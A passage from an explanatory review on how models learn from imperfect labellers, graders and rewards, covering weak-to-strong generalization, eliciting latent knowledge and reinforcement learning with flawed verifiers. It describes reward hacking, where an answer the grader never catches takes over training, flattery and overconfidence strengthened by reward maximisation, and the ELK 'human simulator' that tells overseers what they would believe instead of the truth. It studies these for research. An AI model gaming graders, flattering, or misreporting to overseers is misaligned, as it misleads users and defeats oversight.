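They also prove a result for specialists. Suppose there are ten kinds of case and 20 possible diagnoses, and each of ten doctors is always right on a different kind and guesses at random on the other nine. For any case, the right diagnosis gets 14.5 per cent of the labels and each wrong one gets 4.5 per cent. Every doctor is right only 14.5 per cent of the time overall, but the most likely label is always right. As with the mislabelled digits, this depends on the wrong answers being spread out.

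Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess programs trained on weak players' games. They stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

### Relying on the labeller who knows the topic

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes three ways a model can surpass its labellers. The first is a majority vote among the labellers, which needs a low temperature and uncorrelated errors. The second drops the assumption that every labeller is equally likely to label every input. In real text, lawyers comment on questions of law more often than cryptographers do, so a model that imitates whoever usually writes about a topic will often imitate someone who knows it.

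A model can surpass its labellers even at a temperature of 1. Suppose a chest specialist and a bone specialist each label 95 per cent of images correctly in their own field and 65 per cent in the other's. With equal numbers of chest and bone images, each is right 80 per cent of the time. If a hospital assigns the images at random, a model that samples its answers will also be right 80 per cent of the time. If each specialist instead labels 90 per cent of the images in their own field, the model will be right 92 per cent of the time, more often than either specialist.

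For two labellers $a$ and $b$ and a model that samples, Abreu and colleagues prove that surpassing both requires

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0$$

where $r_a$ is labeller $a$'s expected score on an input and $g_a$ is the share of that input's labels that come from $a$. To beat $a$, the model has to gain on average from the inputs that $b$ labels, so $\mathbb{E}[g_b(r_b - r_a)]$ must be positive. To beat $b$, $\mathbb{E}[g_a(r_a - r_b)]$ must be positive. Adding the two gives the condition. For the specialists, the left side is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. With random assignment the second factor is always zero, which brings back the earlier negative result.

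The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If one radiologist is better than a colleague at everything and labels most of the images, the inequality holds, but a model that samples from the mixture is still worse than that radiologist.

This second route can correct mistakes that most labellers share, because people who provide more labels have more influence on training. Suppose nine general doctors each label one case of a rare tumour and all make the same misdiagnosis, while one specialist labels 20 cases correctly. The specialist would lose a vote with one ballot per doctor, but a model that chooses the most likely answer will give the specialist's diagnosis. A model can also learn a misconception this way, if the people who hold it write more about the topic than experts do.

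### Combining facts that no single labeller held

The third route covers questions that none of the labellers could answer. Suppose a personnel clerk knows that a patient worked at a certain shipyard, and an engineer knows that the shipyard used asbestos. Neither can say which dangerous material the patient worked near. A model trained on both people's records has both facts, but it may not combine them.

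Abreu and colleagues compare two ways of answering such two-step questions. The first is a table with a separate entry for every question in the training data, which has nothing to offer on a new question. The second is a table of single facts that the model consults twice, first for the patient's workplace and then for the material used there. Both fit the training data perfectly, so the labels don't favour either. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, that training prefers simpler solutions. Measuring simplicity by the number of table entries, Abreu and colleagues show that the second method wins once

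$$|D| > |F| + \kappa$$

where $|D|$ is the number of different two-step questions in the training data, $|F|$ is the number of single facts and $\kappa$ is a fixed cost for chaining them. With 1,000 facts and a chaining cost of 50, the model needs more than 1,050 two-step questions.

Each of those training questions has to come from someone who knows both steps. Suppose three patients worked at the shipyard and the shipyard used four dangerous materials. Someone who knows all seven facts can answer 12 two-step questions. If the clerk knows only the first three facts and the engineer only the other four, neither can answer any of them. Labellers who are too specialised therefore give a model many facts but no examples of combining them.

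The preference for simple solutions is an assumption about training. In real networks, the preference may be weaker, or a different measure of simplicity may apply. Abreu and colleagues tested all three routes on language models trained on fictional facts. They point out that the task is easier for a model that writes down the intermediate step, here the name of the shipyard, because it only has to recall two facts in turn. Some labeller knew each fact, so they count this as an example of the second route. None of the three routes covers the discovery of something that doesn't follow from what the labellers knew.

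### What a student inherits from a weak supervisor

A student can also surpass a single weak supervisor whose mistakes are entirely systematic, as Burns and colleagues observed in language models. With no other labellers, the mistakes cannot be averaged out, but the student may be unable to reproduce them.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a bound on the student's error for tasks where the answer is a number, such as the size of a tumour:

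$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit}$$

The supervisor's and student's errors are the mean squared differences between their answers and the right answers. The misfit is the mean squared difference between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 3, the student's error is at most 2.

The proof is geometric. It treats every possible way of assigning sizes to X-rays as a point in space, with the squared distance between two points equal to the mean squared difference between their answers. The student can reach only some of these points, and training moves it to the reachable point nearest the supervisor. The student, the supervisor and the right answer form a triangle. If its angle at the student were less than 90 degrees, a short step towards the right answer would bring the student closer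 to the supervisor, which is impossible because the student is already at the nearest reachable point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of the two sides that meet there add up to no more than the square of the third.

This argument requires that the student can reach the right answer. It also requires the reachable points to form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two reachable points is also reachable, so that the short step stays inside the set. Freezing a network and training only its final layer satisfies the convexity condition, but training every layer generally breaks it. Charikar and colleagues show that the bound still holds, with small extra error terms, if the student can only get close to the right answer and has a limited number of labels. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong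 Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification with cross-entropy. They also cover some cases where the student's set isn't convex, with another error term.

Under the bound, the student's guaranteed gain comes from its failure to match its labels, so a student that reproduces them perfectly has a misfit of zero and no guaranteed gain. But a large misfit is not enough by itself. A student that can only predict the same tumour size for every patient will misfit almost any supervisor, and the bound doesn't apply to it because it can't produce the right answers.

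Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for the error of a student whose answers are weighted sums of fixed features. The error consists of what would remain even with perfect labels, plus whatever part of the supervisor's error the student can represent. The student can't copy a mistake that depends on something its features leave out, such as which scanner took the image. But if the supervisor overestimates tumours in dense tissue and the student has a feature for density, the student copies the mistake in full.

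Li and Cai illustrate this with two situations in which the floor is 2. In both, one supervisor has an error of 8 and the other has an error of 2, for an average of 5.

| Situation | Supervisor's error | Can the student represent that error? | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | No | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| First | 2 | Yes | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Second | 8 | Yes | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Second | 2 | No | 2 + 0 = 2 |

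The students' average error is 3 in the first situation and 6 in the second, although the supervisors' errors are the same size in both. In the first situation, the less accurate supervisor trains the better student.

The formula also shows that a more capable student isn't always better. Giving the student more features lowers its floor, but it also lets the student represent more of the supervisor's mistakes. A student that could represent everything would, with enough labels, copy its supervisor exactly. Extra capability therefore helps only when it makes the right answers easier to represent and the student still can't represent most of the supervisor's mistakes.

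Some common training methods deliberately shrink a learner's answers towards zero to avoid overfitting. Li and Cai give the example of a learner that halves whatever it is taught. If the right answer is 1, perfect labels teach it to answer 0.5, while a supervisor that wrongly answers 2 teaches it to answer 1, because the supervisor's error happens to cancel the learner's.

### Why some clean labels are necessary

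A developer with several weak supervisors has to decide how much weight to give each one. One option is to favour the accurate ones, perhaps after estimating their accuracy from how often they agree, as Dawid and Skene did. Li and Cai prove that weights based on the supervisors' own errors can be far from the best ones, because they ignore which errors the student will inherit. In one of their simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in all directions equally, and 0.34 when they had more structure. They leave open how often accuracy and value to the student diverge in practice.

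The developer can't find the best weights from unlabelled data either, even with an unlimited amount of it. Li and Cai prove this with two situations that have the same inputs, supervisors' answers and trained students but different right answers, so a developer without the right answers can't tell them apart. Every case has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. One supervisor answers $2u + z + v$ and the other answers $-2u + z - v$. The right answer is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ in the first situation and $-(\tfrac{1}{2}u + v)$ in the second.

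In the first situation, the first supervisor has an error of 3.25 and its student has an error of 4.25, so the developer should use the supervisor directly. In the second situation, their errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the developer should use the student. The best mix of training labels also changes, with the weight on the first supervisor falling from five eighths to three eighths. If the developer has no right answers, the safest mix is half and half, which adds 0.25 to the student's error in both situations.

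Here, one reliable answer to one case would show which situation is real. In general, Li and Cai find that the number of clean labels needed to choose good weights is proportional to the number of supervisors minus one, and does not depend on how many features the student has. Going from five supervisors to nine therefore doubles it. This makes weak supervisors most useful when clean labels are scarce and the task is complicated. Once there are enough clean labels, training on them alone works better, unless some mix of the supervisors is almost perfect. These results assume squared error and one linear learning method shared by all the students, and Li and Cai tested them only on synthetic data.

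### True answers and answers that a human would believe

The clean labels have to cover the cases where the two explanations of the data disagree. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem in which humans can't label these cases.

In one thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, calculates what a security camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. A second part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People watch the videos, answer the same questions, and use their answers as labels to train the reporter.

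Two different reporters fit these labels. A "direct translator" finds the part of the predictor's calculations that tracks the diamond and puts it into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person who watched the video would say. Both give the same answers whenever people would be right, but they differ when, for instance, a thief has replaced the diamond with a convincing fake. The predictor's calculations have to include the swap to predict the video correctly, so the direct translator would report it. The human simulator would say the diamond is safe, because a person watching the video would say so.

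Perfect labels don't favour the direct translator over the human simulator, and Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin toss. If people sometimes make mistakes, the labels favour the human simulator. For example, if 20 of 1,000 labels repeat a mistake that a viewer of the video would make, the human simulator matches all 1,000 and the direct translator matches only 980.

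#### Labels from people who know more

Correct labels for cases that viewers would misjudge could reverse this. If the developers added 50 staged thefts that fool viewers and labelled them correctly, the direct translator would still fail to match 20 labels, but the human simulator would now fail to match 50. Christiano and colleagues suggest getting such labels from a person who operates the vault and tries to deceive the viewers. For example, if the camera has 100 software flaws, the operator might exploit flaw 9 while a viewer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90.

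They then give a counterexample to their own suggestion. A reporter that simulated a more careful person, one who checks all 100 flaws, could match the operator's labels and still fail if the system exploited a physical effect that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more about such effects, but a network might learn from data more efficiently than any assistant could explain what it had learned. There would then still be some thefts that nobody could label.

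#### Penalties on the wrong kind of reporter

The alternative is to leave the labels alone and penalise some feature of the human simulator during training. Christiano and colleagues consider several.

- **Complexity.** A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But if the predictor represents the room atom by atom, the dictionary could be the more complicated of the two.
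- **Computation.** A direct translator can reuse the predictor's work, while a human simulator has to reason through the video again. This fails if the human reasoning is easy enough on the training questions. Christiano and colleagues find this approach more hopeful than the previous one, because a well-chosen set of hard questions might give the direct translator a lasting advantage.
- **Use of late results.** The predictor calculates the video last, so a reporter that relies on the video is suspicious. But suppose a thief disables the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. It is then clear that people will believe the diamond is safe before it is clear whether the thief takes it, and a penalty on late results favours the reporter that predicts their belief.
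- **Inconsistency.** If two plans are nearly identical and the tampering is obvious in only one of the videos, a human simulator will report tampering in that one alone, and people could notice the discrepancy. But a reporter might learn to pass every consistency check that people can apply.

Christiano and colleagues want a method that works whatever the predictor is like, so they reject a method if they can describe any plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples therefore do not show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. They think it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained only on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor has already done most of the computation needed to answer them. They also report two common reasons for optimism among other researchers: that this simple approach will be enough, or that weaker systems,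 whose work people can still check, will help to solve the problem before it becomes serious. Christiano put the chance that a method for the worst case exists at about 50 per cent.

#### Replies to the problem

Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), held a contest for other solutions. Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning proposal had to survive all the counterexamples published so far. A prize therefore meant that defeating the proposal would take a new counterexample, not that the problem was solved. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, which with honourable mentions came to $274,000. A reader suggested in the comments on the contest post that the AI's concepts could be forced to match human ones, but ARC thought its existing counterexamples already broadly covered this idea.

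Another response is to search a model's internal workings for what it has learned instead of relying on its answers. *Article Review: Discovering Latent Knowledge*, which discusses a paper by Burns, Ye and colleagues, explains that answers alone can mislead because a language model trained to produce likely text will deny a fact whenever a denial is the likelier continuation. In the extreme case, it could write in fluent Danish that it doesn't speak the language.

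## What theory says demonstrations, raw text and rewards each teach

When a network labels an X-ray, its answer doesn't affect which X-ray comes next. But when a system steers a car or writes a paragraph, each action changes the situation in which it chooses the next one. Such a system can match its teacher closely on the teacher's own examples and still fail in use.

### Demonstrations and errors that grow

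The simplest way to learn from demonstrations, called behaviour cloning, is to record a teacher at work and treat each moment as a labelled example, with the situation as the input and the teacher's action as the label. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound, so the guarantee on the learner's performance worsens with the square of the task's length.

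Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver, and picks a wrong action once in 1,000 steps in the situations that the driver met. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it to a part of the road missing from the recordings, and every later action is wrong too. The program then gets about 5 steps wrong on average in a 100-step drive and about 19 in a 200-step drive. The average nearly quadruples because the longer drive has twice as many chances for a first mistake, and about twice as many steps follow that mistake. If mistakes had no lasting effect, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

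Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the general bound:

$$\text{learner's cost} \le \text{teacher's cost} + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the teacher's situations, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Some tasks do produce quadratic growth in $T$, so no better bound holds for every task. This can happen even when every label is correct, because the inputs in use don't resemble those in training.

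Ross and colleagues saw the problem in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so karts can fall off. Training the program on more laps driven by a human did not reduce its falls, because the laps were much alike and taught it little about recovering from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a near-perfect planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The learner often got stuck against an obstacle because it had no example of what to do so close. A less skilled teacher can be more instructive here, since it sometimes gets into trouble and has to recover.

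Their remedy, called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"), collects labels where the learner needs them:

1. Train the learner on the teacher's recordings.
2. Let the learner drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the teacher what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything, and go back to step 2.

After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track.

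The matching guarantee replaces $T^2\varepsilon$ with $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the learner's own situations and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over right afterwards. A drive in which the learner steers for 50 steps before the teacher takes over differs from one in which it steers for 51 by a single action, which is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and then adds at most $u$ to the loss. Adding up $T$ such differences gives $uT\varepsilon$. If the teacher can get the car back on course within a few steps, $u$ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before.

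DAgger only brings the learner closer to the teacher. If the teacher is a driver who habitually brakes too late, the extra labels teach the learner to brake too late in more situations.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that learning from plain recordings works better than the quadratic bound suggests. Instead of counting errors step by step, they measure how often the learner departs from the teacher anywhere in a run. The two runs are identical until the first departure, so this frequency is the same whether the learner or the teacher chooses the actions, and it can be estimated from the teacher's recordings. A rule that departs from the teacher somewhere in 5 per cent of runs has only a 0.6 per cent chance of matching all of 100 recorded runs, whether each run has 10 steps or 10,000. A departure can spoil at most the rest of the run, so the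 expected number of spoiled steps grows in proportion to the length of the task, not to its square.

This result requires three conditions besides training with cross-entropy. The learner must be able to represent the teacher's rule exactly. It must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do, because a separate rule for each step would give it far more to learn from the same recordings. And the teacher must always act the same way in the same situation. When the teacher's choices are partly random, a single disagreement no longer rules out a candidate rule, and in the worst case the number of recordings needed grows with the square of their length. The number still grows only in proportion to length if the teacher's random choices make little difference to the outcome.

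Foster and colleagues prove that, under the three conditions, querying the teacher can't in general improve on recordings. It can still help when each step has its own rule. They also warn that their theory may leave out practical difficulties, such as a learner that can't represent its teacher. This last problem may explain why querying helped so much in the kart game, where the program steered by a weighted sum of pixel colours and probably could not have reproduced a human driver exactly. In Foster and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall, as a share of the possible reward, did not grow with the length of the task.

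### Raw text and its many authors

A base model learns from demonstrations too, but its teachers are all the people who wrote its training text, and they disagree. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes one way to model such text, in which each document begins with a hidden context and the words then depend on that context. If the hidden context is the kind of author, the best possible prediction of the next word is

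$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(a \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, a), \qquad p(a \mid x) \propto p(a)\,p(x \mid a)$$

where $x$ is the text so far, $y$ the next word and $a$ the author. Each author's weight combines how common that author is with how well that author explains the text so far. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) uses the same two ingredients to describe the best predictor for a collection of artificial languages.

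Suppose experts write 20 per cent of the texts that answer some medical question and give the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Everyone else is right 40 per cent of the time. With no clue to the author, a model that has learned this mixture gives the right answer with probability

$$0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.51$$

Suppose the question contains a technical term that experts are eight times more likely to use. The odds that the author is an expert rise from 1:4 to 2:1, and the chance of a right answer rises to about 77 per cent. If the question instead contains a misspelling that experts are eight times less likely to make, the chance falls to about 42 per cent. The model's parameters are the same in all three cases.

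A temperature near 0 widens the differences. If everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, the model always gets the plain question right, because the right answer has a 51 per cent share, and always gets the misspelled one wrong, because the right answer's share falls to 42 per cent.

The model's earlier answers are also part of the text. If it answers one such question wrongly, the mistake is evidence that the author is not an expert, and the chance that it gets the next one right falls from 51 per cent to 41. After a right answer, the chance rises to 60. Mistakes therefore cluster, although the model is still right 51 per cent of the time overall. Real authors who get one question wrong are also more likely to get the next one wrong, and the model reproduces that pattern correctly, so this is not the compounding that Ross and Bagnell described.

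*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that language models infer from the context whether the writer belongs to a group of truthful or untruthful authors, and continue in the same manner. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to chatbots. It suggests that a base model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that later training mostly refines one of them, the assistant.

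If Marks and colleagues are right, a fine-tuning example teaches a model more than the answer it contains, because it is also evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. Researchers have found that a model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests may also produce statements about wanting to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is more likely than most people to be malicious. When the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, writing it shows only obedience, and the wider hostility does not appear.

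Anthropic's researchers are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour this explains. In their shorter post on the work, *persona selection model*, they say they do not know whether later training also gives a model goals of its own, beyond producing plausible text, or whether longer and more intensive training will make future models less like the characters in their training text.

### Whether predicting people takes more skill than being one

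*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that a model trained on human writing isn't necessarily limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list numbers followed by their prime factors. Its author can pick two primes, say 53 and 61, multiply them and write the product first. A reader who sees only 3,233 has to factor it to predict what follows, and for large numbers factoring is vastly harder than multiplying.

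His other examples are less artificial. The results section of a scientific paper records what happened in an experiment, so predicting it well requires knowledge the researchers lacked when they began. An essay may have taken days to write, but the model has to predict each word in a fixed and fairly small number of calculation steps. Even mistakes can be hard to predict. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who has to work out which errors her character would make. Playing those errors correctly doesn't mean she is as error-prone as the character.

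Yudkowsky's argument is about a model's ability, and it doesn't imply that the finished model will use that ability to give better answers. If most authors would get a medical question wrong, an ideal predictor capable of producing the right answer would still assign most of its probability to wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues' proof that sampling from a mixture of labellers can't beat the best of them is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's claim.

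In the LessWrong discussion of *gpts are predictors not imitators*, one critic says Yudkowsky makes a type error when he claims that a language model's training task is harder than being a human, because "being a human" is not a task with a definite standard of success. Another objection is that human brains also predict their sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly compares language model training to the theory that brains learn by predicting what they will sense next. Yudkowsky answers that he meant only to rebut the claim that training on human text gives a model no reason to acquire abilities that humans lack, not to compare perfect performance at the two tasks. The objections do not refute that narrower point, and some of his critics accept it.

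Another commenter doubts that any practical network could get so good at prediction. The commenter adds that text which manipulated people into handing over the world would be a prediction error, since no author in the data would have written it. The first objection is about what networks can achieve, which a description of their training goal can't settle. The second assumes that the model really becomes a pure predictor. A later reviewer says the question no longer mattered in practice by 2024, because developers had stopped training their models only on human text.

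One more objection brings back compounding errors. A commenter attributes it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A language model learns to continue text that people wrote, but when it writes at length it is continuing its own. If it wrongly announces in a chess commentary that the queen has been captured, it has left the territory of its training data, since chess books don't make that mistake, and it then treats the statement as true. Its position is like that of the program stuck against an obstacle in *Super Mario Bros.*

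Foster and colleagues' work suggests that such drift is possible but not inevitable. Language models meet two of their conditions, because they train with cross-entropy and use the same parameters for every word. But human authors are too unpredictable to count as a teacher who always acts the same way, so the worst case remains quadratic. A second commenter points out that people also make slips mid-analysis, then notice and fix them. A model could learn to do this from text that shows the corrections, though most published writing leaves them out.

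### Rewards

Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem, because the grader scores the system's own attempts and so covers the situations that the system actually reaches. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a common version for language models. For one programming problem, a round of training might go like this:

1. The model writes eight answers.
2. The grader runs each program against some tests and gives it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose two pass.
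3. The training software subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each score and divides by the standard deviation, 0.43. The passing answers now have +1.73 and the failing ones −0.58.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the answers with positive numbers likelier and the others less likely, each in proportion to its number.

As a formula, the change to the parameters $\theta$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \hat A_g\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_g \mid x)$$

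where $G$ is the number of attempts, $\hat A_g$ the adjusted score of attempt $y_g$, $\pi_\theta(y_g \mid x)$ the probability that the model gave to that attempt, and $\eta$ the size of the step. Supervised learning with cross-entropy uses the same expression, with the label in place of $y_g$ and a constant 1 in place of the score. So a demonstration pulls the model towards an answer from outside, while a reward can only strengthen or weaken answers that the model already produces. If all eight attempts fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing. Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training therefore can't teach a model to solve a problem on which it never succeeds, however long it continues.

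Graders make mistakes, as labellers do. Rad and colleagues ask what happens when right answers pass at one fixed rate and wrong answers at another. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers that are wrong, and $J$ the pass rate of right answers minus the pass rate of wrong ones. In the simplest version of their model,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the scores. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction.

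Suppose right answers pass 90 per cent of the time and wrong ones 30 per cent, so $J$ is 0.6. If half of a model's answers are right, 60 per cent of all its answers pass. Right answers pass more often than this average, so training makes them more common until, in the long run, the model gives only right answers. If right answers instead pass 40 per cent of the time and wrong ones 50 per cent, $J$ is −0.1. Wrong answers now pass more often than average, so training makes them more common until the model is always wrong. This happens even to a model that starts out 99 per cent right, though slowly at first.

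The condition is mild. If a model is right only 5 per cent of the time, about 86 per cent of the answers that pass the first grader are wrong, because the model produces so many more wrong answers to begin with. A model trained once to copy the passing answers would therefore be right only 14 per cent of the time. But if it repeatedly makes new attempts and learns to copy the ones that pass, the odds of a right answer triple in every round, and after six rounds it is right about 97 per cent of the time. With the second grader, the odds shrink by a fifth in every round. Real reinforcement learning takes many small steps instead of a few large ones, but the odds move in the same direction.

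If the grader misjudges right and wrong answers at the same rate $n$, then $J$ equals $1-2n$, which is also the factor by which random label errors shrink the gap between a good rule and a bad one. Random errors in either labels or grading slow learning but don't change what the system eventually learns. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a $J$ of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect grader, and their tests on programming problems agreed with the prediction that learning reverses direction when $J$ crosses zero. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, also found that noise in a grader weakens learning.

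### When one kind of wrong answer always passes

Rad and colleagues model every wrong answer as equally likely to pass, but real graders miss some kinds of error more than others. A set of tests for a program may miss one kind of shortcut every time, and a model can learn to use that shortcut during training.

Suppose a model's answers to a problem start out 50 per cent right, 45 per cent wrong in ordinary ways, and 5 per cent wrong in a way that the grader never catches. The grader passes 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the ordinary wrong ones. It therefore passes 37 per cent of all wrong answers, so $J$ is 0.90 − 0.37 = 0.53, well above zero.

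When the model repeatedly copies its own passing answers, the ordinary mistakes soon disappear, and after four rounds it is right 86 per cent of the time. From then on it gets worse. Nearly all its remaining mistakes are the uncaught kind, so a wrong answer is now more likely to pass than a right one, and $J$ is negative. By round 22 the uncaught mistake is more common than the right answer, and by round 44 it makes up 91 per cent of the model's answers. The share of answers that pass rises throughout, from 64 per cent to 99 per cent.

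A model trained to imitate the original set of answers would instead make the uncaught mistake 5 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near 0 it would never make the mistake, because half of its examples are right. An imitator copies an error about as often as the error appears in its data or, at a low temperature, drops it if another answer is more common. A system that maximises reward moves towards any error that scores better than the right answer, even if the error was rare at the start.

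The example depends on the grader rejecting some right answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) consider a grader that passes every right answer along with some wrong ones, which they call hacks. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check grades the answers.) Right answers and hacks then earn the same reward, so repeated copying would leave the ratio between them unchanged. Gradient training can still change that ratio, because a parameter change that makes one answer more likely also affects others.

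Moya and colleagues prove that the share of hacks among the passing answers grows exactly when

$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Here $q$ is the current share of hacks among the passing answers. Each $\bar s$ is the direction of parameter change that makes one group of answers more likely: hacks ($H$), right answers ($G$) or rejected answers ($N$). The first term is positive if changing the parameters to favour right answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over right answers. The second term is never negative and grows as hacks become more common, so hacking can reinforce itself.

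In the simplest case, the model chooses among three answers, one of each kind, and has one adjustable number for each. The first term is then −1 and the second is $2q$, so the hack's share of the passing answers grows only if it is already more than half. In a real network the first term could be positive. Moya and colleagues mention tasks in which a model should work out a general rule from examples, but the grader also accepts a bare list of the examples' labels. A change that makes the model rely more on the examples might help it find rules but help it even more to list labels.

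*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a dispute over whether a model only inherits its accepted errors from the base model or whether reinforcement learning amplifies them. According to the paper, existing theory supports inheritance, but practical training takes small steps on parameters shared across many problems, which could change the outcome.

Training records can't show which of a model's passing answers are hacks. Moya and colleagues prove that, if the grader is the only source of information, the attempts, scores and parameters would look the same whether all the passing answers were right or some were wrong. A monitoring program that uses only these records therefore can't reliably tell the two cases apart, and no adjustment based on the records can be guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing right answers. Designers need some correct labels from another source. Moya and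 colleagues propose audits, in which someone checks a sample of the passing answers, and derive a correction to training that uses the results.

### Rewards learned from preferences

For many tasks no automatic check exists, and developers train a reward model on raters' choices instead. The usual method gives each answer a number, $r$, and assumes that the difference between two answers' numbers determines how often raters choose one over the other:

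$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training with cross-entropy fits these numbers to the recorded choices. If raters choose $A$ over $B$ three times in four, $A$'s number ends up about 1.1 higher than $B$'s. If they split evenly, the two numbers end up equal. Only the differences between numbers affect the fit, so adding 10 to every answer's number would change nothing.

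A slight preference among raters thus becomes a small but consistent reward. If raters choose the more confidently worded of two otherwise equal answers 60 per cent of the time, the reward model learns to score that answer about 0.4 higher. A system that copied the raters' choices would use the confident wording 60 per cent of the time, whereas one that maximises the reward would use it every time. The same would happen with flattery if raters slightly preferred it.

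To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If $p_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to an answer and $p(y)$ the probability that the trained model gives to it, training maximises

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \; - \; b\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and $b$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rad and colleagues give the solution for a single problem, which in this notation is

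$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}$$

The objective can be rewritten as a constant minus $b$ times the divergence between $p$ and this solution, so it is largest when the two are equal.

When $b$ is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every answer, so the model still imitates whatever the starting model imitated. As $b$ shrinks towards zero, the model comes to give the highest-scoring answer almost every time, provided that the starting model gives that answer some probability. Values in between produce a mix of the two behaviours. If the starting model uses confident and cautious wording equally often, a $b$ of 1 gives confident wording 60 per cent of the time, which matches the raters' rate, and a $b$ of 0.1 gives it 98 per cent of the time.

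The penalty has a similar effect on the grader with one blind spot. If each answer's reward is its chance of passing, the formula gives these results:

| Penalty strength $b$ | Right | Wrong, ordinary | Wrong, never caught | Passes the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 50% | 45% | 5% | 64% |
| 1 | 62% | 31% | 7% | 72% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 4% | 14% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 58% | 0% | 42% | 94% |
| 0.02 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 99% |

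A moderate penalty works best in this example because it lets the model drop its ordinary mistakes before the uncaught one comes to dominate its answers. Rad and colleagues show that if the grader passes wrong answers more often than right ones, the model still ends up worse than it started, although the penalty keeps it from being wrong every time.

Choosing $b$ is also difficult for designers who see only the last column, because the pass rate keeps rising as the penalty gets weaker. They would have to check some of the answers by other means to find out that accuracy peaks near 0.2.

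## Experiments that change the labels or rewards on purpose

Most of the theory above assumes unlimited data and a learner that can represent the right answer. To see what happens in real training, researchers take data with trustworthy answers and corrupt some of them. They train one model on the corrupted data and another on the original, then test both against correct answers.

### Image classifiers with wrong labels

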